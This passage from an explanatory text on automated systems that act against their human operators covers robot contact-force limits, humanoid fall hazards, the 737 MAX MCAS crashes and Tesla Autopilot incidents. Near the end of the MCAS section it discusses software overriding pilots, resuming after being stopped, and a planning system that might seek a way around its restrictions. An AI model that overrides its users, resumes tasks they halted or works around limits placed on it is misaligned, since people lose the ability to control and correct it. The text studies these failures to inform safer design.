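*Power and force limiting* allows contact but limits its severity. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its second part now includes the contact limits from an earlier document, ISO/TS 15066, unchanged, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The revised standard also no longer describes robots themselves as collaborative. It uses the term only for applications, which include the tool, the workpiece and the task, because a gentle arm may be holding something dangerous.

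*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that robots that stop when they touch someone react too slowly to reduce the first spike in force by much. The robot therefore has to be moving slowly enough before it makes contact.

Zanella and colleagues derive the permitted speed from a simple model. A robot with effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a stationary body part with effective mass m_H. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the soft tissue.

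1. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is m_R·v / (m_R + m_H).
2. By then the two masses together have lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where μ is the *reduced mass*, given by 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.
3. The lost energy is now in the compressed tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k.
4. Setting these energies equal, with F at its permitted maximum, gives

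v_max = F_max / √(k·μ)

For the hand, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list a maximum force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The force limit doubles to 280 newtons for a brief knock. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore counts as 10 kg, which gives

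μ = (0.6 × 10) / (0.6 + 10) = 0.566 kg

v_max = 280 / √(75,000 × 0.566) = 1.36 m/s

That is a normal walking pace. The same calculation for the face gives about 0.14 metres per second, because the limit for the face is only 65 newtons and is not raised for brief contact.

The hand in this example can move away. A hand flat against a table cannot recoil, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy object and μ becomes the full mass of the robot. The lower limit of 140 newtons then also applies, because the robot may keep pressing.

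| Robot's effective mass | Speed limit, free hand | Speed limit, pinned hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 1.50 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| 10 kg | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| 100 kg | 1.32 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

A robot's weight makes little difference when it hits a free hand, because the hand is so light that any of these robots knocks it aside. But a pinned hand has to absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy, so making the robot ten times heavier cuts the permitted speed to about a third.

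Zanella and colleagues point out that the published method only partly reflects this. It lowers the force limit for a pinned body part but leaves the part's mass unchanged, as if it could still recoil. The method therefore permits the 10 kg robot to move at 0.68 metres per second. At that speed, on the same spring model, the force on a pinned hand would peak at nearly 590 newtons, more than four times the limit. Zanella and colleagues recommend the stricter calculation whenever the robot could trap someone.

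Even deciding which limit applies can be difficult. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that ISO/TS 15066 defines clamping in one place by whether the body part can recoil, and in another also by how long the force lasts. Many robots now back away after a collision. If one strikes a hand on a table and immediately retreats, the contact counts as clamping under one definition but not the other, so two careful engineers could permit speeds that differ by a factor of two.

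DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, traces the limits on both force and pressure to research on people. For the pressure limits, researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 volunteers and recorded when pressure turned into pain. The limits are the third quartile of the results, which in the usual sense of the term means that about three quarters of the volunteers already felt pain at or below the limit. A robot that obeys the standard can therefore still hurt someone a little. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even the least serious grade of injury.

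Some engineers think the resulting speeds are too low. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the speed limit "severely conservative", partly because it assumes that the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues answer convincingly that the force peaks before any bounce begins. There is a stronger objection to the rule that sets the robot's effective mass at half its moving mass. The rule usually overstates the effective mass, but it understates it in some postures. For example, a nearly straight arm that strikes end-on can't fold out of the way, so it hits like a much heavier object.

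### What the limits leave out

A force-limited arm can still bump a worker's hand, but its design limits how much harm the bump does. The arm has no information about harm and would hit a cardboard box in the same way. Its speed limit works without predicting what the worker will do, whereas Winfield's robot could fail to help someone because it predicted their path wrongly. However, the limit protects the worker only from the kinds of harm that its designers measured.

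Kirschner and colleagues note that the force and pressure limits for robots touching people cover only blunt contact, so they don't apply to cuts from a blade. The pressure limit for the back of the hand is 190 newtons per square centimetre, so a force of 140 newtons is acceptable only if it spreads over at least 0.74 square centimetres. A blade that touches 0.01 square centimetres would reach that limit at 1.9 newtons, roughly the weight of an apple. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots, quoted in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, asked whether an application is acceptable if the robot is "wimpy" but is handling a knife.

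The formula also doesn't cover a load that the robot drops. A part that falls one metre lands at about 4.4 metres per second, however slowly the arm was moving. Even when the robot grips a heavy part firmly, the part's inertia usually pushes the contact force over the limit. DGUV considers large, angular or heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of shared work.

On most robots the safety limits are settings, which someone can get wrong. A new program, a different gripper or worn brakes can also change the force of a collision even if the settings stay the same. DGUV therefore asks for yearly inspections and new measurements after changes. A robot that is too weak to injure anyone doesn't have this problem. The 2025 standard has a separate class of robots, Class I, with its own test of maximum force, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. Their control systems have to meet lower requirements,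 according to IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machine safety. The revision also added cybersecurity requirements, which make sense when safety limits are stored in a computer.

Unlike a fence, force limits can still protect a worker who has gone inside to clear a jam. But many of the machines in Layne's records, such as forklifts and presses, could not work with so little force, so workers around them still depend on guards and lockout. Layne's data end in 2017, only a year after ISO/TS 15066 appeared, so they can't show whether the contact limits have reduced injuries.

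The limits also slow the robots down. Zanella and colleagues calculated speeds for the Franka Panda, a light research arm. If its controller has no information about who is nearby, the limit is 0.10 metres per second, because the robot might trap someone's face. If sensors can establish that the robot could only bump a person's arm or chest, with nothing behind the person to trap them, it may move more than ten times as fast.

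An owner could recover much of the lost time by letting the robot move quickly when people are far away and applying the force limits only when they come close. But the worker's safety then depends on the sensors again. If the system misclassifies the head of a worker leaning in as a forearm, it will permit a speed that is safe for a forearm but too fast for a head.

### Robots that fall over when they stop

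An arm fixed to the floor can usually stop safely, though it may leave someone trapped, so DGUV requires a way for people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. A two-legged robot may topple if it loses power. As a rough estimate, if it falls like a uniform rigid rod 1.7 metres tall pivoting at its feet, its top would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second. That is five times the speed at which the 10 kg arm may hit a free hand, and the falling robot could weigh as much as a person.

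Existing standards leave a gap for industrial robots that must balance to stay upright. According to the original proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that must balance, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial settings. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. It was still unfinished in June 2026, when ISO listed it as a committee draft. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about 2028. A second part, on installing these robots safely in a workplace, will come later.

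Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* claims that China already has a complete national standard for humanoid robots and that this standard certifies the robot's intelligence, whereas North American rules certify the workspace. If so, the two approaches would protect people from different hazards. A test of the robot's intelligence might show that it recognises a person in its path, but a heavy robot could still injure that person by falling on them.

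*International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* observes that until the international standard arrives, companies that use two-legged robots themselves bear the risk of a robot falling and injuring someone. They can keep people farther away than the robot is tall, but this gives up most of the benefit of a robot built to work among people. Designers could also have the robot crouch or kneel before it shuts down, which would shorten the fall. But the robot needs power and a working controller until it reaches the ground, and an emergency stop may be necessary because one of these has failed.

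## The Boeing 737 MAX and the software that pushed against its pilots

A worker can push a force-limited robot arm aside, but the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners could not overcome software that kept pushing the nose down, even when they pulled back on their control columns with forces of 90 pounds or more. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), had a simpler job than a robot vacuum cleaner. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

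### What MCAS sensed and moved

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward. When the nose is already high, they tend to lift it higher, so the pilot doesn't have to pull as hard as certification rules require. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. Indonesia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) and Ethiopia's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022) describe how MCAS worked.

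A vane on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle passed a threshold that depended on speed. It then tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The stabilizer's position runs from 0 units (fully nose-down) to about 17, with 4 as neutral. MCAS moved it by 0.27 units a second, so a nine-second activation shifted it by about 2.4 units.

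The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. Two flight control computers alternated running MCAS from flight to flight, and each used the vane on its own side.

Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabilizer. But five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS issued a new command if the measured angle was still high. KNKT traces this behavior to an assumption that pilots would trim the aircraft fully back into balance. With a faulty vane, the measured angle could stay high whatever the pilots did, and if they trimmed back less than MCAS had moved the stabilizer, each cycle left it further nose-down. If the stabilizer started at 5 units and the pilot restored 1.4 units after each 2.4-unit command, it would reach the nose-down limit on the fourth command.

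Normally, pulling back on a 737's column stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing suppressed this safeguard whenever MCAS was active. The pilots could still cut power to the stabilizer's motor with either of two cutout switches, but this also disabled their own trim switches, so they had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabilizer.

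### Lion Air 610

The day before the accident, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor after repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. The replacement read 21° too high. The recommended test equipment was not available there, so the engineer used a permitted alternative. It did not reveal the error, and the engineer kept no record of the readings.

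MCAS activated repeatedly on the next flight, to Jakarta. The crew stopped it with the cutout switches and flew on, a decision KNKT considered "highly unusual", FlightGlobal reports. After landing, they reported some of the malfunctions but did not mention the switches or the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The next crew therefore had no written record of the problem or of the action that had solved it.

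An "AOA DISAGREE" message should have appeared when the two vanes differed by 10° or more for ten seconds. But the MAX's software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing had found the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

On the morning of 29 October, the stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds. The captain had the flaps extended again, which kept MCAS inactive for more than two minutes, but neither pilot had any manual or training that explained the link between the flaps and MCAS. The crew then retracted the flaps again, with no recorded discussion.

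KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations over the next five minutes. The captain countered all of them, each time returning the stabilizer to between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, read it aloud and answered air traffic control. The runaway-stabilizer checklist would have led the pilots to the cutout switches.

The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The stabilizer was at 5.4 units when MCAS next activated.

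| MCAS command | Stabilizer afterwards | First officer's trim | Stabilizer afterwards | His pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second | 3.5 | – |
| 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds | 3.4 | 65 lb |
| 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds | – | 93 lb |

Before his last attempt, he had restored only 0.6 of the 5.7 units that MCAS had removed. The flight data recording ended 66 seconds after the captain's request. All 189 people on board died.

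### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Less than five months later, the left vane on the Ethiopian aircraft failed just after takeoff. Its reading jumped to 74.5° while the right vane's reading stayed near 15°. The captain, who had flown about 8,100 hours, got the autopilot to engage on the third try, but it disconnected after 32 seconds. As the flaps finished retracting, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain trimmed back to 2.3, and five seconds later MCAS activated again.

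This crew used the cutout switches at the suggestion of the first officer, who had 361 flight hours. That cut power to the stabilizer about 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, so the third MCAS command had no effect. But the stabilizer was still at 2.3 units, which kept the nose heavy, and the crew had to pull back on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds. The first officer tried to trim manually and reported that it wasn't working. Air loads on the tail grow with speed, and the aircraft was flying faster than its limit of 340 knots.

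The engines were still near takeoff thrust. The faulty vane had corrupted the left-side airspeed, and when the flight management computer detected a mismatch, it stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The pilots received no explicit alert about this, although an overspeed warning sounded for the rest of the flight.

After about two and a half minutes, someone restored power to the stabilizer, perhaps to use the electric trim. The data show two short nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabilizer to 1 unit. The aircraft pitched more than 40° nose-down, and the recorders stopped 23 seconds after that activation began. All 157 people on board died.

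### Design, maintenance or crew?

KNKT found the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, but it also listed failures by others. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that KNKT named nine contributing factors, with Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that would not have happened without the other factors. According to *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019), KNKT criticized the airline for not grounding the aircraft after its previous flight, the first officer for not knowing the procedures, and both pilots for poor coordination.

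The Ethiopian investigators put far more weight on the design. *Uncommanded Inputs* (Werfelman, 2023) quotes their probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS. *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (AviationPros, 2023) says the American and French investigators accepted Boeing's role but also considered pilot error critical. The French agency's summary, *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* (BEA), lists a damaged sensor, inappropriate crew actions and MCAS activation together.

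Accounts differ on whether the crew could have saved the aircraft. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which believed that "appropriate crew management" would have allowed a recovery. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* says that opposing MCAS became increasingly difficult and eventually impossible. Both can be right about different moments in the flight. If the crew had reduced thrust and trimmed fully before cutting power to the electric trim, they would probably have had a controllable aircraft, but each omission made the next step harder.

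The investigators also disagreed about the crew's preparation. The NTSB called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent operators the information four months before the crash. Aviation Week notes, however, that pilots received instructions but no formal training. A pilot who has read about the cutout switches may still not know how hard the trim wheel is to turn at high speed.

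The NTSB also thought that an object, most likely a bird, had broken the vane off, whereas the EAIB pointed to earlier electrical and flight control faults that a bird strike could not explain. The cause matters for preventing sensor failures, but MCAS would have responded to the false reading in the same way either way.

Better calibration might have saved the Lion Air flight, and better crew management might have saved the Ethiopian one. Software that compared the two vanes would have prevented both crashes, because the right-hand vane was working each time. The design therefore deserves the most weight among the causes.

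Boeing's design relied on assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. According to a US House committee's 2020 investigation, federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator. In the accidents, the first nose-up trim came about 11 seconds after MCAS began its first command on the Lion Air flight and 14 seconds after on the Ethiopian one. The Ethiopian captain was already pulling on the column by then, so he had first reacted sooner, but pulling alone did not move the stabilizer back.

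### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. Before it allowed flights again in November 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required a working disagreement alert, new simulator training and the main software changes that Boeing had described in 2019.

| Earlier weakness | Change | What the change achieves |
|---|---|---|
| One bad vane could trigger MCAS | Both vanes must agree | Makes this event impossible if the comparison works |
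| MCAS resumed after pilots countered it | One activation per false high reading | Limits severity |
| Repeated commands could overpower the column | A maximum that the column can override | Limits severity |
| Many aircraft gave no disagreement alert | Alert on every aircraft | Makes harm rarer if crews respond correctly |
| Manuals and training left out MCAS | New procedures and simulator training | Makes harm rarer |

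The FAA also required Boeing to separate some of the stabilizer's wiring to guard against a different fault that could move the stabilizer without a command.

When the two sensors disagree, the new software can't determine which is wrong, so it switches MCAS off. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. If ice jammed both vanes at the same false angle, their readings would match and MCAS could still activate. The second and third changes would then limit its push to what the pilots could overcome.

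No publicly known accident since the MAX returned to service has involved MCAS. The best-known MAX accident in that time was in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft. The two MCAS crashes came within about two years of the first deliveries, so almost six years without another, in a larger fleet, is encouraging. But the effects of the new software and the training can't be separated using this record, because both were introduced together and every MAX pilot now knows about MCAS.

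### Was it an adverse action?

MCAS worked as programmed, but on a false reading from a failed vane, much like the thermostat with the stuck thermometer. The natural default is for MCAS to do nothing. On its previous flight, the Lion Air aircraft had the same faulty sensor and landed safely after the crew switched off the stabilizer's motor, which is unusually good evidence of what would have happened under that default. MCAS also went far beyond what the pilots had asked for, since they were commanding the opposite.

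MCAS could not have done better as programmed, because it neither used data from the other vane nor was written to take the pilots' resistance as a sign of error. Its makers could have prevented the action before the first crash, because they knew that one vane could be wrong. They had offered an alert for disagreeing vanes on the previous 737 since 2006.

The software's adverse action was even more clearly avoidable before the second crash. By then, Boeing and the FAA knew what a faulty vane could do, but they relied on written instructions to pilots until new software was ready. Engineers rank instructions last among safeguards, and grounding the aircraft would have removed the hazard. Grounding would have been very expensive, but the FAA's duty as regulator was to the passengers, who had no way of judging the risk.

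### How simple can such a system be?

MCAS may seem too simple to call autonomous because it applied a fixed rule to a few measurements. It did not compare alternatives or have a goal that it could pursue in another way, so it made no choices in the ordinary sense. If autonomy requires choosing between options, MCAS was not autonomous.

A definition of "autonomous" that excludes MCAS may be fair as a matter of usage, but it also excludes much of what made MCAS dangerous. The program determined when to act and how far to move the stabilizer, without anyone's approval. It acted on a false assessment that the wing was close to a stall, whereas a stuck pedal can work against a driver without assessing anything. An assessment that can be wrong, power over something important, and no need for permission seem to be about the minimum a system needs to act against its human partner.

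The crashes also support the earlier conclusion that a system can oppose its operators without being self-aware. The software waited five seconds and pushed again because of a timer and an assumption about how pilots trim, though it might have seemed determined to win to someone in the cockpit.

More capable systems can share these weaknesses. Designers should ask the same questions about the inputs and authority of an agent that acts on one unchecked source or resumes a task after its user has stopped it. They should also test overrides in the conditions where people will use them, since the cutout switches disabled the pilots' electric trim when they needed it most.

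Boeing's repair of MCAS is harder to copy in more complex systems. Boeing could limit MCAS because it had one output, a few inputs and a safe off state, while a system with thousands of possible actions may have no single quantity to limit. MCAS also was not designed to search for ways around its restrictions. After the Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor it controlled, MCAS only sent the motor another command, which had no effect. A system able to plan might have tried a different control, so the success of the MCAS redesign is not evidence that similar limits would restrain such a system.

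## Cars that steer themselves while a driver watches

The driver of a partly automated car usually has only an ordinary licence and a screen of warnings to accept, whereas the 737 MAX pilots had professional training and a checklist that could have stopped MCAS. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver is responsible for watching the road and being ready to take over at any moment. The Society of Automotive Engineers classes this as level 2 automation. The best-known example is Tesla's Autopilot, which combines a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

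Level 2 driving is a form of *shared control*, in which a person and an automatic system can both act on the same controls. Drivers can override Autosteer immediately by turning the wheel, so they don't have to struggle against it as the pilots did against MCAS, but they first have to notice that something is wrong.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why noticing a failure is hard. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they can't automate, such as rescuing the process when the automation fails. Skills fade without practice, so someone who has only been watching may take over clumsily just when the situation calls for unusual skill. Operators also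 need time to work out what the process is doing. The most reliable systems give operators the least practice, so those systems may require the most training.

Bainbridge also claimed that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She cited Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step a second and press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened about 12 times each half-hour. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance changed little after that.

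Mackworth's subjects still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps, so his results don't show that monitoring is impossible. But a driver who missed more than a quarter of dangerous steering errors would be very unsafe. Conditions in a car are also less favorable than in Mackworth's experiment, where people had nothing else to do and the jumps came every few minutes. A driver may have a phone within reach, and a good steering system makes dangerous errors much less often.

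Another of Bainbridge's ironies applies less well to cars. She argued that if a computer makes better decisions than people, a person can't judge whether those decisions are right. But an attentive driver can often see at a glance that the car is leaving its lane. In the fatal crash in Mountain View, California, the car's mistake would have been obvious to anyone watching.

### The last ten seconds at Mountain View

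On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. The highway ahead had a *gore*, a paved triangle that separates a lane from an exit and isn't meant for traffic. At its far end, a collapsible cushion called a crash attenuator shielded a concrete barrier. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs what happened from the car's records.

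| Time before impact | Distance to attenuator | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | More than 560 feet | Followed another car at about 65 mph |
| 5.9 seconds | 560 feet | Steered left towards the gore |
| 3.9 seconds | 375 feet | Lost track of the car ahead and began to accelerate from 62 mph |
| 0 | 0 | Hit the attenuator at 71 mph |

The car accelerated because the driver had set a cruising speed of 75 mph and the system no longer detected anything in its way. The system gave no warning, and the driver neither braked nor steered. He died in hospital that day.

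Tesla's engineers suspected that Autosteer had briefly lost the lane or had followed the line on the left of the gore, because the line on the right had faded. Bright sun may also have affected the camera, but the investigators found that a person could easily see both lines. Automatic emergency braking did not activate because Tesla, like most manufacturers, had designed it mainly to recognise vehicles.

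A game was open on the driver's phone, and its data use was consistent with him playing it. Phone records showed that it had also been active during his commute on each of the previous four days. Yet he knew the car had trouble near the gore. It had steered left there on 27 February and 19 March, and both times he had corrected it within two seconds. After the second incident, he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

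The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working. Another crash had crushed it 11 days earlier, and the highway agency had not yet replaced it. The driver in that crash had hit it at more than 75 mph and lived. A working attenuator would have made the Tesla crash less severe, whatever caused the car to leave its lane.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

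Autopilot checked whether the driver was paying attention by measuring the slight force of hands on the steering wheel. On this kind of road, it displayed a warning after three minutes without any force. It had warned the driver earlier in the trip, but not in the last 15 minutes.

An earlier warning would probably not have saved the driver, because the car hit the barrier less than six seconds after it began to steer left. European rules require a visual warning within 15 seconds. Tesla later shortened its own delays, but at 90 mph one of its cars could still travel for ten seconds, or a quarter of a mile, before warning the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, found that most crashes give a driver less than three seconds to detect the danger and react.

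A hands-off warning can encourage the driver to keep watching, but it can't serve as an alarm for a particular hazard. In an NHTSA study that the NTSB cites, drivers were more attentive when prompted after two seconds of disengagement than after seven. The NTSB considers the force on the wheel a poor measure of attention because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone.

The 2018 Cadillac CT6 already had a better way to measure attention, an infrared camera that tracked the position of the driver's head. In 2017, after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing its path in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find more effective ways to check attention and to add safeguards that would limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. By 2020, Tesla was the only one of the six that had not officially responded to the request about attention.

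Cameras haven't solved the problem. The NTSB has since investigated two fatal crashes from 2024 that involved Ford's hands-free system, which uses a camera to monitor the driver. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists limitations of driver monitoring among the issues in the Philadelphia crash, where alcohol was also an issue. A camera can show that a driver is facing forward, but not that he is sober enough to react or is thinking about the road. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a discussion of the Mountain View findings, urges regulators to set minimum requirements for how these cars interact with their drivers.

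### Two million cars and one software update

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car it had made for the US market with any version of Autopilot. Tesla conceded in its filing, as quoted by NHTSA, that the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with the regulator's findings about driver monitoring but agreed to add warnings and alerts. It sent them to the cars as a software update. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), nearly 99% of the cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had received the update by January 2026.

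The Autopilot update reached almost every car, but it's unclear whether it worked. NHTSA began investigating that in April 2024, after at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the update failed, because we can't tell whether the crash rate rose or fell without knowing how many miles were driven on Autopilot.

PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the regulator tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference between updated and older software in when the warnings began. This suggests that blocking the camera, accidentally or deliberately, could remove at least part of the new protection. Part of the remedy was also optional, and drivers could switch it off again. The inquiry appears to be still open in late 2026.

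Even if the warnings work as intended, they can only make inattention rarer. Tesla could have made some misuse impossible by using a map to restrict Autosteer to suitable roads, provided the map and the car's position were correct. It told drivers that Autosteer was for highways with a central divider and no cross traffic, but the software let them use it on almost any road where it could detect lane markings.

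### The Key Largo verdict

The lack of such a restriction mattered in a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, Electrek reports. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

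In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company's share of the damages was $243 million, most of it punitive. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 because the evidence had "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending as of late 2026.

Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that a defect caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The driver, McGee, accepted responsibility from the beginning, and Tesla stressed that his foot was on the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's control of the speed. That weakens the claim that the car acted entirely without instruction. But McGee wasn't asking it to run a stop sign, and a driver who trusted Autopilot less might not have bent down. The victims' side argues that Tesla misled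 him about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business association, warns the court against creating a duty to install safety features that aren't standard in the industry. This concern is reasonable if a jury is judging an old car by later technology, but it is weaker here because, about 18 months before the crash, the NTSB had recommended restricting where drivers could use such systems. Plaintiffs' lawyers reply that liability encourages companies to make safer products, Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

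### Braking for nothing

At Mountain View, the car failed to brake for a real obstacle. Many Tesla owners have had the opposite problem, which they call phantom braking. Their cars suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with no vehicle ahead. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation that eventually covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars.

A car's software never knows for certain that something is in the way. It estimates a probability, *p*, and has to brake at some threshold. If M is the cost of failing to brake for a real obstacle and F is the cost of braking for nothing, braking has the lower expected cost when

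pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If a missed obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds about 0.1%. At that threshold, it would brake for nothing roughly 1,000 times for each real obstacle. Drivers would hate this, and many would switch the system off and lose its protection. That makes false alarms worse than the simple calculation assumes, so the best threshold is higher.

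False alarms can also outnumber correct ones in a system that is usually right, because roads contain so many harmless things. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs, bridges and shadows for every real obstacle. If it brakes for 99% of the obstacles and only 0.1% of the harmless objects, it will brake unnecessarily about ten times for every obstacle it detects. A higher threshold for braking might reduce this to one false alarm per obstacle, but the car might then miss 10% of the obstacles instead of 1%.

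Designers can escape this trade-off only with better information, for example from a sharper camera, improved software or a second kind of sensor. Complaints about phantom braking increased when Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and relied on cameras alone, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). But they also increased after publicity about a braking recall that year, so the missing radar may not explain the whole rise. The phantom braking came from cruise control and related driver-assistance features, not from the emergency braking system.

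Tesla released software updates in early 2022. NHTSA had about 300 complaints of unexpected braking when it opened its investigation that year, but received only 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard. Owners may get used to a fault or stop reporting it, but the fall in complaints is large enough to suggest that the updates made false braking much rarer.

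Phantom braking was an adverse action because nobody had asked the cars to slow down and keeping going would have been better. It did relatively little harm, partly because drivers felt it immediately and could press the accelerator. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems should "fail obviously", and phantom braking is much more obvious than a slight turn of the wheel while the driver is looking at a phone.

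### What the systems prevent

Tesla's lawyers said the Key Largo verdict would hinder the development of life-saving technology. There is strong evidence of benefit for automatic emergency braking, which can help when drivers aren't paying attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has found that emergency braking combined with a collision warning cuts front-to-rear crashes by about half.

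The evidence for continuous automatic steering is much weaker. In 2024, the institute and its sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims, studied partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes beyond those that emergency braking and similar features already prevented. The institute also rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems that year and gave 11 of them its lowest rating.

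Tesla reports that cars on Autopilot travel several times as far between crashes as the average American car. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile anyway. Suppose people driving by hand crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere, and drive equally far on both. They would average one crash every 1.6 million miles overall. A system used only on highways would then look 2.5 times as safe as the average driver even if it prevented no crashes.

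These results are compatible with de Winter's argument that automation prevents more crashes than its critics acknowledge, but they suggest that emergency braking accounts for most of the crashes prevented. The insurers' studies cover particular systems, and more capable ones might do better.

### Avoidable by whom?

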